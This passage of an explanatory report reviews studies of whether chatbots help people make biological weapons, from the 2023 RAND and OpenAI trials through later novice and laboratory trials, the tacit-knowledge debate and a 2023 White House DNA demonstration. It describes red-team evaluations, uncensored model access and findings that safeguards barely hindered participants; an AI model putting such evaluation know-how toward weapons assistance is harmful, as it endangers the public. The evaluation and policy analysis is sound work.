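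His other statistical argument is weaker. He noted that more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, which happens one time in 32. But the five results weren't independent, as coin tosses are, because the same 50 experts did every task. If the group with GPT-4 happened to include a few stronger scientists, they could have raised its results on all five.

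Even a statistically significant result would not have shown how dangerous GPT-4 was because, as OpenAI acknowledged, nobody knew how large a difference in scores would matter to an attacker. The scoring rules also made the results harder to interpret. Someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it, so, as Walsh pointed out, a person who made one early mistake could score about the same as a person who knew nothing.

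### How a small sample can hide a fourfold difference

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, its threshold for concern. Four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached it on the task of preparing an agent for release, compared with one of the 25 with only the internet. Marcus called this a fourfold increase in the chance of success.

If GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 experts would have reached the threshold anyway, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17 per cent of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 helped.

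It is equally weak evidence that GPT-4 did not help. Suppose instead that GPT-4 raises an expert's chance of success from 4 to 16 per cent. Two groups of 25 would usually produce only a few successes in total, and the split between them would vary a lot from one experiment to the next. Using Fisher's exact test, a standard method for such small counts, researchers would find a significant difference only about one time in five. The rest of the time, they would accurately report no significant difference even though GPT-4 had a fourfold effect.

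A study would need about 90 people in each group to detect such an effect four times in five. For experts alone, researchers would have to recruit, pay and supervise 180 people with doctorates, each of whom would learn something about making weapons. OpenAI gave this last concern as a reason for keeping its experiment small.

People nevertheless took "no significant difference" to mean "no difference". In their review at the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues listed the RAND and OpenAI results and judged that public chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. The two studies were consistent with that view, but also with an effect large enough to worry about. OpenAI's phrase "at most a mild uplift" has the same problem, because its study could have missed a large effect and so could not set an upper limit.

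### Who proposed and paid for the studies

Mouton and colleagues thanked Jason Matheny, RAND's president, for emphasising the importance of research on AI and biological risks, which makes him the most likely source of the idea, or at least its sponsor. They cited the MIT exercise and Amodei's testimony among the claims that made the question worth testing. RAND paid for the study from gifts and its own operating income. The report does not name the AI companies that gave access to the models. RAND's team wrote the scenarios and Gryphon helped with the overall design, but no public document records which approached the other.

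OpenAI presented its experiment as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for judging severe risks from its models. Casagrande co-wrote the paper with OpenAI staff, and Gryphon wrote the tasks and marking schemes. OpenAI almost certainly paid for the study, since it supplied the model and described the cost of paying participants as considerable. It did not say who first proposed the study, but the link to its risk policy suggests it was someone inside the company.

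Walsh observed that a company testing its own product has an apparent conflict of interest, while outside researchers with their own money may not get the model versions they most need to test. OpenAI could give its experts a version of GPT-4 that answered everything, but RAND tested only models that still had their safeguards.

### Later planning trials and higher risk ratings

The results began to change within a year. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1-preview model, unlike its earlier models, helped trained experts plan an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons significantly more than searching Google did. The company still said the model could not meaningfully help novices. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, objected that OpenAI's tests did not clearly establish this.

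Anthropic ran small trials with novices. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) reported that people using the company's then-latest model wrote somewhat better plans for obtaining a biological weapon than people without a model. Even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

In the later trial, in which people using Claude 4 models had a clear advantage, participants had up to two days to write a plan. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Deloitte, which had taken over Gryphon's business the year before, marked the plans. Only a large effect would show up in groups this small, so the result suggests a real change since 2023 but gives little idea of the exact size. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted Anthropic's finding that both new models still made "critical errors that would have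 prevented real-world success for many actors".

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes the threshold for these safeguards as covering models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain biological weapons and use them. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but it explained that its policy also requires the safeguards when it has not yet determined that a model is far enough below the threshold.

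Anthropic's policy requires evidence of safety, so an inconclusive trial would be a reason for more protection. OpenAI and RAND treated inconclusive results as mildly reassuring in January 2024.

OpenAI moved in the same direction a few weeks later. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology, according to Fortune (2025). That summer OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse websites and carry out tasks, as "High capability" in biology. NTI's *Risky Business* explains that the rating means OpenAI saw a risk of the system meaningfully helping novices. OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. The new ratings reflect both better models and a decision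 to act before the evidence is complete, so they are not measurements of what a novice can do.

### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

The broadest comparison came from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, the nonprofit with which Esvelt is affiliated. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which novices tried to solve eight sets of difficult biology problems on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between using chatbots and only the internet. Another 47, with technical training but little or no experience of complex biological experiments, worked on programming and longer design tasks, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Those assigned to use chatbots could consult several leading models from mid-2025 and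 compare their answers.

Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with the internet alone to more than 17 per cent with chatbots. Zhang and colleagues describe this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each condition. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. The odds ratio is quite uncertain, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87, but even the low end is a substantial effect.

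On a test about human pathogens, novices with chatbots scored 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for novices without them and 31 per cent for experts using the internet. Novices with chatbots beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The comparison somewhat favoured the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The chatbots often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49 per cent alone, while novices using them scored 25 per cent. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but someone who can't judge an answer may reject a correct one or choose the wrong model when two disagree. Novices' lack of knowledge therefore still gave some protection against misuse in mid-2025, though less than before.

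Novices showed no benefit from chatbots on one long virology task, scoring 53 per cent with them and 58 per cent without. This result is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, which may have removed the step where a chatbot helps most, finding the right source. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer.

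About 90 per cent of the people with chatbots gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This suggests that safeguards barely hinder people working on exam-like questions, which a filter may not flag even when the knowledge is dual-use. It is weaker evidence for Zhang and colleagues' interpretation, that safeguards barely hinder misuse.

Anthropic's virology trial of Mythos Preview, a more powerful model, also found a large effect. *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's 2026 system card, reports average scores ranging from 0.27 for people without a model to 0.68 for those using Mythos Preview as an agent that could carry out a series of steps by itself. People helped by Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those helped by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

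### What the later trials imply about the 2023 forecasts

Casagrande made the most testable prediction in December 2023, when he wrote that, unless somebody prevented it, the next year's models would make few enough errors to support a scientific plan with many steps. This had not come true by March 2025, when the best plan by a novice using Claude still contained fatal mistakes. Critical errors were still common in the Mythos Preview trial a year later.

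But he was right about the direction, and the change was fast. In 2023 RAND found no advantage from using a chatbot. By 2026 people with a chatbot were scoring more than twice as high as people without one in Anthropic's trial, and novices with one were outscoring experts in Scale AI and SecureBio's. In December 2025 RAND itself published the paper in which Brent and McKelvey argue that current models increase the risk of biological weapons.

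These trials report averages, so it is harder to judge from them whether Amodei's larger warning came true. An average of 4.3 critical errors could mean that everyone made about four, or that most people made five or six and a few, the people Amodei was warning about, made none.

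## The objection that written knowledge is not enough to make a weapon

Someone with a flawless written plan for a biological weapon still has to do the laboratory work. Some scholars of past weapons programmes think that difficulty with this work, far more than a lack of information, is why nearly everyone who tried to make such a weapon failed. The best known are Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, deputy director of the biodefense programme at George Mason University, and Kathleen Vogel, who trained as a chemist before turning to the social study of science. If they are right, the tests of 2022 and 2023 missed the main obstacle by judging only what a chatbot or its user wrote.

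### Skills that people do not write down

Tacit knowledge includes judgement as well as manual skill. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gave the example of biologists who say their cells look happy. An experienced person can see this at a glance but struggles to explain it, and may not even realise it is a skill, so it never gets into the written method.

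Documents also leave out more ordinary details. Laboratories adapt standard methods to their own equipment and rarely record the changes. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, quotes her view that blueprints, protocols and scientific papers are all "incomplete reservoirs of knowledge".

One of her examples, from outside biology, concerns measurements of the quality of sapphire. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported results that Western laboratories could not match, and some Western scientists suspected them of making up the figures. Later, a visitor from the former Soviet Union showed a British laboratory the method. The sapphire hung from a thread, which the Soviet scientists had greased with oil from their own skin instead of animal grease. Even after seeing this, the British scientists needed about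 a year to get the same results.

Anyone could have written down the skin-oil trick in one sentence, and a chatbot trained on that sentence could pass it on. The year of practice is harder to replace. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, drew a similar distinction. He described "somatic" tacit knowledge, such as the muscle memory for handling a pipette; "weak" tacit knowledge, such as small changes to a method that nobody has recorded but somebody could explain; and "communal" tacit knowledge, which comes from combining the expertise of many people. He expected chatbots to help little with the somatic kind, but thought they could coach a user through the weak kind and replace some of the communal kind by drawing on many disciplines at once.

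### What former weapons scientists said

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet weapons programmes. The Americans said it took them about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough to use them as weapons, although their programme had recruited from Harvard and MIT. In the 1970s the Soviet Union opened an institute called Vector and staffed it with accomplished virologists. These recruits spent five years learning weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists from another institute trained them.

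In another Soviet case, an institute that had developed an anthrax weapon sent a second institute a sample and 400 pages of instructions. The second institute tried for two years to reproduce the weapon and failed. The developers then came to help in person, but the work took another three years, and the resulting weapon was different from the original.

Vogel described a similar problem in open science in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal. In 2002 virologists in New York State made poliovirus from materials that anyone could buy, which alarmed policymakers. But one ingredient worked only if the person preparing it had learned to judge by sight and feel when it was ready. People without that skill failed to repeat the experiment, even with the written protocols and free access to the materials. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley added that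 a visiting researcher from Belgium spent a year in the New York laboratory learning to make the ingredient and succeeded there, but could not make it after returning home.

These cases show that skilled teams often could not reproduce a working process from another team's documents alone. They are weaker evidence about what a small group could do today, because the two governments wanted weapons they could produce in bulk, store, and release with predictable results. Someone trying to start an epidemic would not need all of that. The Soviet programme was also slow, but it eventually produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, according to a report cited by Eden and colleagues.

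Some former weapons scientists thought the work was hard only after they had to describe it in detail. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked one of them, a Russian, whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said that of course they could. She then asked him to describe each stage. At each one he thought of something else they would have to know, and by the end he had decided it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. Asking about every stage naturally brings up more difficulties, but the change is still a reason to distrust experts' quick judgements, including those about how dangerous a chatbot's answer is.

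Critics of this research can reply that the programmes used old tools. Luca Righetti, who interviewed Ben Ouagrham-Gormley for Hear This Idea, pointed out that her cases of failure in Iraq, South Africa and Japan all came from the twentieth century. She answered that a new tool helps only people who can use it. Libya, for instance, bought centrifuges for enriching uranium and left them in their crates because nobody knew how to operate them. According to George Mason University's summary of the interview (2024), her position on AI is that new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. She did not rule out someone using AI to make a weapon one day.

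The two sides also disagree about how fast biological skills spread. Vogel cited case studies in which new biotechnologies typically took 35 years to mature and become useful. Gryphon estimated that a technique reaches people with little skill or money in under 4.5 years. These figures measure different things, because a method can become routine in laboratories decades before anyone builds a successful product with it. Gryphon's figure is the better guide to who could make a known virus, though turning one into a dependable weapon may be closer to what Vogel's figure measures.

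### Aum Shinrikyo

Both sides use the case of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s and failed with both. Its lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, had a doctorate in virology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers this the wrong expertise, because the cult had chosen bacteria. She argues that skill with one agent helps little with another, so a group that switches agents has to start learning again.

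Sandbrink thought a chatbot might have helped Endo with two problems. Endo apparently did not appreciate the difference between the botulinum bacterium and the toxin it produces, which ChatGPT could explain when Sandbrink tested it in June 2023. Endo also failed to turn a harmless strain of anthrax into a dangerous one, although he had the relevant protocols. Sandbrink suggested an AI assistant could have given him instructions suited to his situation and helped him find out what was going wrong.

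A textbook could have corrected the first mistake, so it was not really a case of tacit knowledge. Endo may not have known he needed to look it up. Here a chatbot has an advantage over a library, because it can bring up a point the user never thought to ask about. The anthrax failure is closer to what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley means by tacit knowledge. Endo had the written method and could not make it work, and nobody can know whether coaching would have been enough.

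She also blames secrecy for such failures. A secret programme keeps its people apart, so someone who has solved a problem may never meet the person who needs the solution. Its leaders also tend to choose loyal people over competent ones. South Africa's programme, for example, put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. Chatbots could weaken this barrier. Sandbrink pointed out that if AI eventually lets one person do work that once took a large team, a secret group will have fewer people to coordinate and trust.

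### The argument reaches chatbots

In November 2023 Semafor asked biosecurity scholars what they thought of the AI companies' warnings. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that an AI model might replace some of the experts a weapons effort needs, but could not reproduce the practical wisdom gained from laboratory work. Michael Montague, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said that nobody could predict how a new pathogen would behave among people, since virologists could not do this reliably even for new strains of the virus that causes COVID-19.

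*Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) argues that whether a virus spreads depends much more on its hosts and their surroundings than on the virus itself. The COVID-19 virus has about 25 genes, while the people it infects have about 27,000, and habits such as wearing masks matter too. A designer therefore cannot calculate how far a new pathogen will spread and has to test it in the real world or something very like it. Montague thinks that only a malicious group with large resources could do this. He also thinks a more intelligent AI would not solve the problem, because the necessary data do not exist. He compares it to solving Y = X + 7 with no other information.

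Montague estimates that testing for spread is tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the earlier steps, but he offers no measurements for this. His argument also applies only to new pathogens, because a virus that has already caused a pandemic is known to spread. He replies that doctors and governments would recognise a known virus such as smallpox, already have vaccines for it, and would probably contain it. That reply depends on how well governments respond, which has little to do with how hard the virus is to make.

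Casagrande disagreed in the same article. He was surprised by how much science the models knew, but this did not answer the objection, because nobody doubted that chatbots contained a lot of written science. A better answer was the Gryphon specialist's finding that models could solve common laboratory problems like a postdoctoral researcher. This implies that some of the weak tacit knowledge Sandbrink described was already in the models' training text.

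The chatbots in Esvelt's classroom exercise told the students that they could pay a contract laboratory to do some of the work. Its technicians would already have the practical skills the students lacked. This is a serious reply to the claim that attackers must have these skills themselves, but nobody in the class tried it. A customer would still have to get past any checks the laboratory made and judge whether the results were right. The Soviet institute with its 400 pages of instructions also shows that handing work to skilled people elsewhere can go badly.

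Semafor's reporter found that AI researchers who worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned these difficulties. This was a fair criticism of OpenAI's system card, which cited no biosecurity research, but less fair to people who had come to AI from biosecurity. Sandbrink cited Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book and called tacit knowledge a "crucial open question". Casagrande had proposed studying how tacit knowledge affected hostile groups years earlier, in his work on gain-of-function research.

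### A blogger checks the citations

About two weeks before the Semafor article, 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science*, which checked every source on biological risk in a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper about when developers should publish the weights of powerful models. 1a3orn argued that biological weapons can justify restrictions only if two things are true. A model must offer information that people could not easily get elsewhere, and the lack of that information must be a significant obstacle to making a weapon. The second condition is a general form of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection.

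None of the sources met both conditions. The policy paper cited OpenAI's system card as evidence that GPT-4 could re-engineer harmful compounds, but OpenAI was writing about compounds already described online. The paper also cited Sandbrink on how models could make known weapons more accessible, but he called the risks largely speculative and left open whether chatbots were better than search engines. 1a3orn thought Anthropic's statements about its work with Gryphon were the best evidence available, though nobody outside the company could examine the underlying data.

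To explain the second condition, 1a3orn supposed that a lack of knowledge made up only 0.1 per cent of the difficulty of making a weapon, so a chatbot could remove no more than 0.1 per cent of the difficulty. This is correct if difficulty means time or money, which add up across steps, but wrong if it means the chance of failure, because the chances of success at each step multiply. For example, someone with a one in two chance of getting the information right and a one in 1,000 chance of success in the laboratory has an overall chance of one in 2,000. A perfect source of information would double that to one in 1,000, even though nearly all of the difficulty is in the laboratory. The overall chance would still be very small, but the doubling would matter if thousands of people tried.

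Several readers objected in the replies to *Propaganda or Science* that the policy paper had not called for a ban on existing open models. The paper said in a footnote that it did not claim these models were already too dangerous, and it asked developers to assess each model before publishing the weights. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but answered that the policy paper used the dangers of models in the indefinite future to support policies that would start soon. One of the policy paper's co-authors agreed that the criticism of the biological sources had some merit.

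The criticism of the citations has held up better than the conclusion some readers drew from it, that chatbots were harmless. Neither the lack of good evidence in 2023 nor the history of the Soviet programme could show what better models would do. To find out whether a model can make up for a lack of experience, researchers had to test models on knowledge that comes from experience, and then have people use them while working in a laboratory.

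### Laboratory problems on paper

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to examine the first of these. Its questions describe problems that come up in virology laboratories and test whether a person or model knows how to deal with them. Anthropic reported that by 2025 Claude had overtaken human experts on the test, although the experts answered questions only in their own specialities. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots also helped virology novices, who scored about 5 per cent with the internet alone and 28 per cent with chatbots.

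These results are strong evidence against the idea that practical advice about laboratory work can pass only from one scientist to another. They fit Sandbrink's prediction that models would be able to supply weak tacit knowledge. They also support a warning that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made in a joint call for laws against using AI to make biological weapons. According to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*, they wrote that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions.

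But in each exam question, an expert has already noticed that an experiment is going wrong, picked out the details that matter and described them in the correct terms. A novice looking at a dish of dying cells may not see anything wrong, and so may never ask the question that the model could answer. A written exam also does not test whether anyone could carry out the model's advice.

### Novices in a laboratory

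In Anthropic's 2024 laboratory trial, all eight participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The company suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people believed, though the procedures were basic.

A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and chatbots. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The staff taught them safety and the basics of using chatbots, but no biology. Participants had to work out how to do each task and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant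 ones.

The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring how much RNA was in a sample. Together they resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. People with chatbots could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in August, during the last weeks of the trial.

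Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | Internet only | With chatbots | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.76 |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

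Chatbots therefore made no visible difference to the main result, but they probably helped people grow cells. People with chatbots also succeeded at this about six days sooner, and as a group they got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the last four tasks. Combining the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

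Too few people succeeded for the trial to settle the question. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the chatbot group to complete the central tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Completion rates were so low that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Besides being wrong about the chatbots, the forecasters had expected about twice as many people to succeed without one as actually did.

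Supporters of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view can cite the high failure rate. About 95 per cent of participants with chatbots did not finish the central tasks, although they had eight weeks, a good laboratory and models that scored higher than virologists on written questions. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the novices struggled to get accurate answers from them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because a video shows what to do with one's hands. People who used chatbots more did not do better at growing cells.

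The internet group's results are harder for her side to explain. Five of its members, who had almost no laboratory experience, completed all three central tasks in at most 156 hours, with no teacher and no chatbot. More than half of the group learned to keep cells alive, which depends on seeing whether cells look healthy, the skill she had used as an example. She had also told Hear This Idea that she did not think a machine could take over that judgement. The trial does not show whether she was wrong about this, because although sixty per cent of the people with chatbots uploaded images for the models to analyse, those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed.

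None of this contradicts her main finding about weapons programmes. The tasks in the trial are routine in biology laboratories. The Soviet virologists at Vector already had such skills and still needed five years to learn the ones specific to weapons. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them, and their participants did not have to hide their work.

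| Type of knowledge | Virology Capabilities Test | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Somatic | Not tested | Tested on routine tasks |
| Weak | Tested, with experts describing the problem | Tested, with novices having to notice and describe the problem |
| Communal | Hardly tested | Hardly tested, because people worked alone on separate tasks |
| Particular to weapons | Not tested | Not tested |

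The trial is also weak evidence about trained scientists, who already have the manual skills. The models it used are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

### Whether the early testers consulted these scholars

There is no public sign that anyone invited Ben Ouagrham-Gormley or Vogel to take part in the tests of 2022 and 2023. Neither was among the 41 testers whom OpenAI thanked by name. In her Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mentioned other people's experiments with ChatGPT and a project of her own that she was still developing. Vogel's CV lists many publications on intelligence analysis and AI, but none about testing chatbots for help with weapons. This is weak evidence that they did not take part, since companies often kept their testers' names private and an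 adviser may have nothing to publish. Gryphon's workshops alone included more than 20 biosecurity experts whom the firm did not publicly name.

Their absence would fit a pattern Vogel had complained about in 2013. As far as she could tell, American intelligence agencies had filled their outside advisory panels on biological threats with scientists and left out the social scientists who studied how laboratories work. The AI companies had a practical reason to do the same. They needed people who could judge whether an answer about a virus was correct, and a virologist can do that better than a scholar of the Soviet programme. The scholar would have been more useful in deciding what to test, because she would have asked who would use the answer and what else that person would need to be able to do.

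The laboratory trial of 2025 did address those questions. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, funded it together with the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the study. Righetti, one of the study's two senior authors, had questioned Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at length about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues say their advisory board was made up of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security.

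## The White House demonstration and the late arrival of government testing

The US government had funded much of the country's biodefense expertise for decades, but it learned what chatbots could do with biology largely from outsiders. In April 2023, Casagrande carried a black box into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, which houses many White House staff. Bloomberg's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes the box as slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly, and a chatbot had provided the recipe.

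Casagrande briefed officials on Gryphon's early results. He told them that chatbots could help terrorists choose an agent and get the materials for it, and that AI would soon help people design pathogens worse than those in nature. Riley Griffin, the reporter who uncovered the story, heard about the briefing from officials who had been in the room. In Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), the host says that the DNA frightened the officials, but that they were more startled to learn a chatbot had helped Casagrande decide what to put in the tubes. Casagrande called the box a stunt.

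### Two accounts of the box

*Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a post on a chemist's blog, preserves more of the Bloomberg article by quoting several paragraphs. A rather different version appeared in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

| | Bloomberg | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Claude | ChatGPT |
| Who questioned it | Casagrande's team | Esvelt |
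| Who got the DNA | Esvelt, at Casagrande's request | Not stated |
| Who filled the box | Casagrande | Esvelt |
| Who carried it | Casagrande | A colleague of Esvelt, not named |

The two accounts agree that Esvelt helped prepare the box, that somebody else took it to the meeting, and that nobody had assembled the contents into a pathogen. Some of the differences may come from two separate conversations with chatbots. Gryphon's team could have asked Claude which pathogen to choose, and Esvelt could then have asked ChatGPT how to make it and what to buy. The accounts also differ slightly on who filled the box, but Esvelt may have sent packed tubes that Casagrande then arranged.

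Each version also gives the larger role to the man who was probably its reporter's source. Bloomberg had witnesses from the meeting, so it is the better source for the date, the place and who carried the box. But those witnesses knew about the earlier conversations only from what Casagrande told them. Esvelt gave The New York Times transcripts of other chats, and he would know what he had typed in 2023, though he was describing it about three years later. Casagrande's written statement to the Senate in December 2023 does not mention the box, so it cannot show which version is right.

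If they used Claude, the demonstration grew out of testing that Anthropic had requested and paid for. If they used ChatGPT, anyone with an account could have done the same. In either case, biosecurity specialists made the decision to show officials DNA. According to the passages Chemjobber quotes, Anthropic left Casagrande free to brief the government on his findings, and he then asked Esvelt for the DNA. Neither account mentions an official asking for the demonstration.

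### What a box of DNA can show

The box showed that a person could use a chatbot's advice to order DNA and that suppliers would fill the order. It didn't show how often the advice would be right, because the officials saw one pathogen that had worked out on paper and none of the mistakes and fabrications that Gryphon's specialists had also recorded.

The demonstration did not measure uplift. A supplier had good reason to trust Esvelt, while a stranger might have had more trouble. Esvelt and Casagrande could also both tell a good answer from a bad one.

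Chemjobber scoffed that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak or a strawberry plant and said he could assemble a virus from that. He thought university libraries were a much better source for an attacker than ChatGPT. He was right that the hard part was still to come, and Bloomberg also noted that the materials were not infectious without technical laboratory work. But the comparison with a steak goes too far, because scientists have made a virus from purchased DNA fragments, which nobody could do from a steak. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from a Washington research institute, describes how two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus in 2017 for about $100,000, using fragments that a company had made and posted to them.

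The horsepox case also weakens the demonstration as evidence about AI. Skilled virologists had turned mail-order DNA into a virus five years before ChatGPT existed, so the tubes mostly illustrated a weakness in the sale of DNA. Only the advice concerned chatbots, and officials could not see it in the tubes, so they had to take Casagrande's word for it.

### Briefings, contracts and tests before October 2023

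There is good evidence that American officials had heard about a test run by someone else before October 2023, some evidence that an agency had paid for research, and little evidence about whether the government had run a test itself.

Officials heard from Casagrande and also received briefings from Anthropic itself. Some federal body was apparently paying Gryphon for work in this area by the time the White House issued its first order on the subject. The evidence is a list of Gryphon's clients from Rush, who did not say which US department had hired the firm or whether that department had bought tests, advice or something else.

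Neither Casagrande's Senate statement nor Anthropic's July post mentions a test run by the Departments of Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Defense or Energy, or by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. Casagrande wrote that nobody had yet made a large enough comparison to establish how much chatbots help an attacker. He knew the field and its federal customers well, but his statement was only "a high-level summary of what can be shared publicly".

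The absence of public evidence is a fairly good reason to doubt that a department ran a substantial open test, but a poor reason to doubt that it ran a secret one, which would have been less likely to become known. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a department had or had not run a test. If an open test would have become known nine times in ten, finding no trace of one lowers the probability that it took place from 50 to about 9 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If a classified test would have become known only three times in ten, finding no trace lowers the probability only to about 41 per cent (0.35 ÷ 0.85).

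Some government testing may have been secret, especially at the Energy Department, whose laboratories routinely handle secret weapons information. In July 2024 Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that Energy was preparing a classified report on AI and radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic has dated its work with the National Nuclear Security Administration to April 2024, but that work concerned nuclear weapons.

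In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Energy Department to develop tools for testing models and Homeland Security to evaluate whether AI could be misused to make biological weapons. He would have had less need to ask for either if a department already had the tools and the answer. Most likely no department had run a large test of whether chatbots could help people misuse biology by then, although small or secret trials remain quite possible.

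### From the chief executives' meeting to the voluntary commitments

Casagrande's briefing had no visible effect on what the White House said in public over the next few weeks. On 3 May 2023 a senior official held a White House press call about a meeting with AI companies the next day. When a reporter asked which threats the government had in mind, the official listed autonomous vehicles, cybersecurity, biased decisions about housing and jobs, surveillance, deepfakes and unemployment, but not biology. The official did add "and beyond" to the security risks, and may not have wanted to discuss weapons with the press.

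The next day Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. *Pool Reports of May 4, 2023* (Kane, 2023) records that Biden dropped in and that the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, took part. The law firm Akin Gump's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023) lists the topics as openness about AI systems, checks on their safety and effectiveness, and their security against attack. Amodei could draw on three months of Gryphon's work by then, so he could have raised biology in the closed meeting, but no published account says that he did.

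The White House also announced a public test of several companies' models, to be held that August at DEF CON, a large hacker convention. The official called it the first public assessment of multiple language models. Thousands of people were to check the models against the administration's principles on rights and risk. The convention was a sensible place to test for bias, but a poor place to test whether models would help with weapons, because any dangerous answer a participant obtained would have spread to a crowd.

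Public documents mentioned biology by 21 July, when seven companies made promises that the administration had negotiated with them. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their systems before release, with their own staff and outsiders, and to guard against major risks "such as biosecurity and cybersecurity".

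It is not clear that the government put biosecurity on this list. Anthropic, the company with a biology project under way, wrote that it had been pleased to "advocate for and join in" the commitments. Callahan later called them "pretty generic". They left most practical questions open and gave no federal agency a test to run. The Associated Press's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of them called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account.

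### The executive order

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order Biden signed on 30 October, was the first to assign this work to specific departments. It sets its deadlines as a number of days from signing, from which the dates below are calculated.

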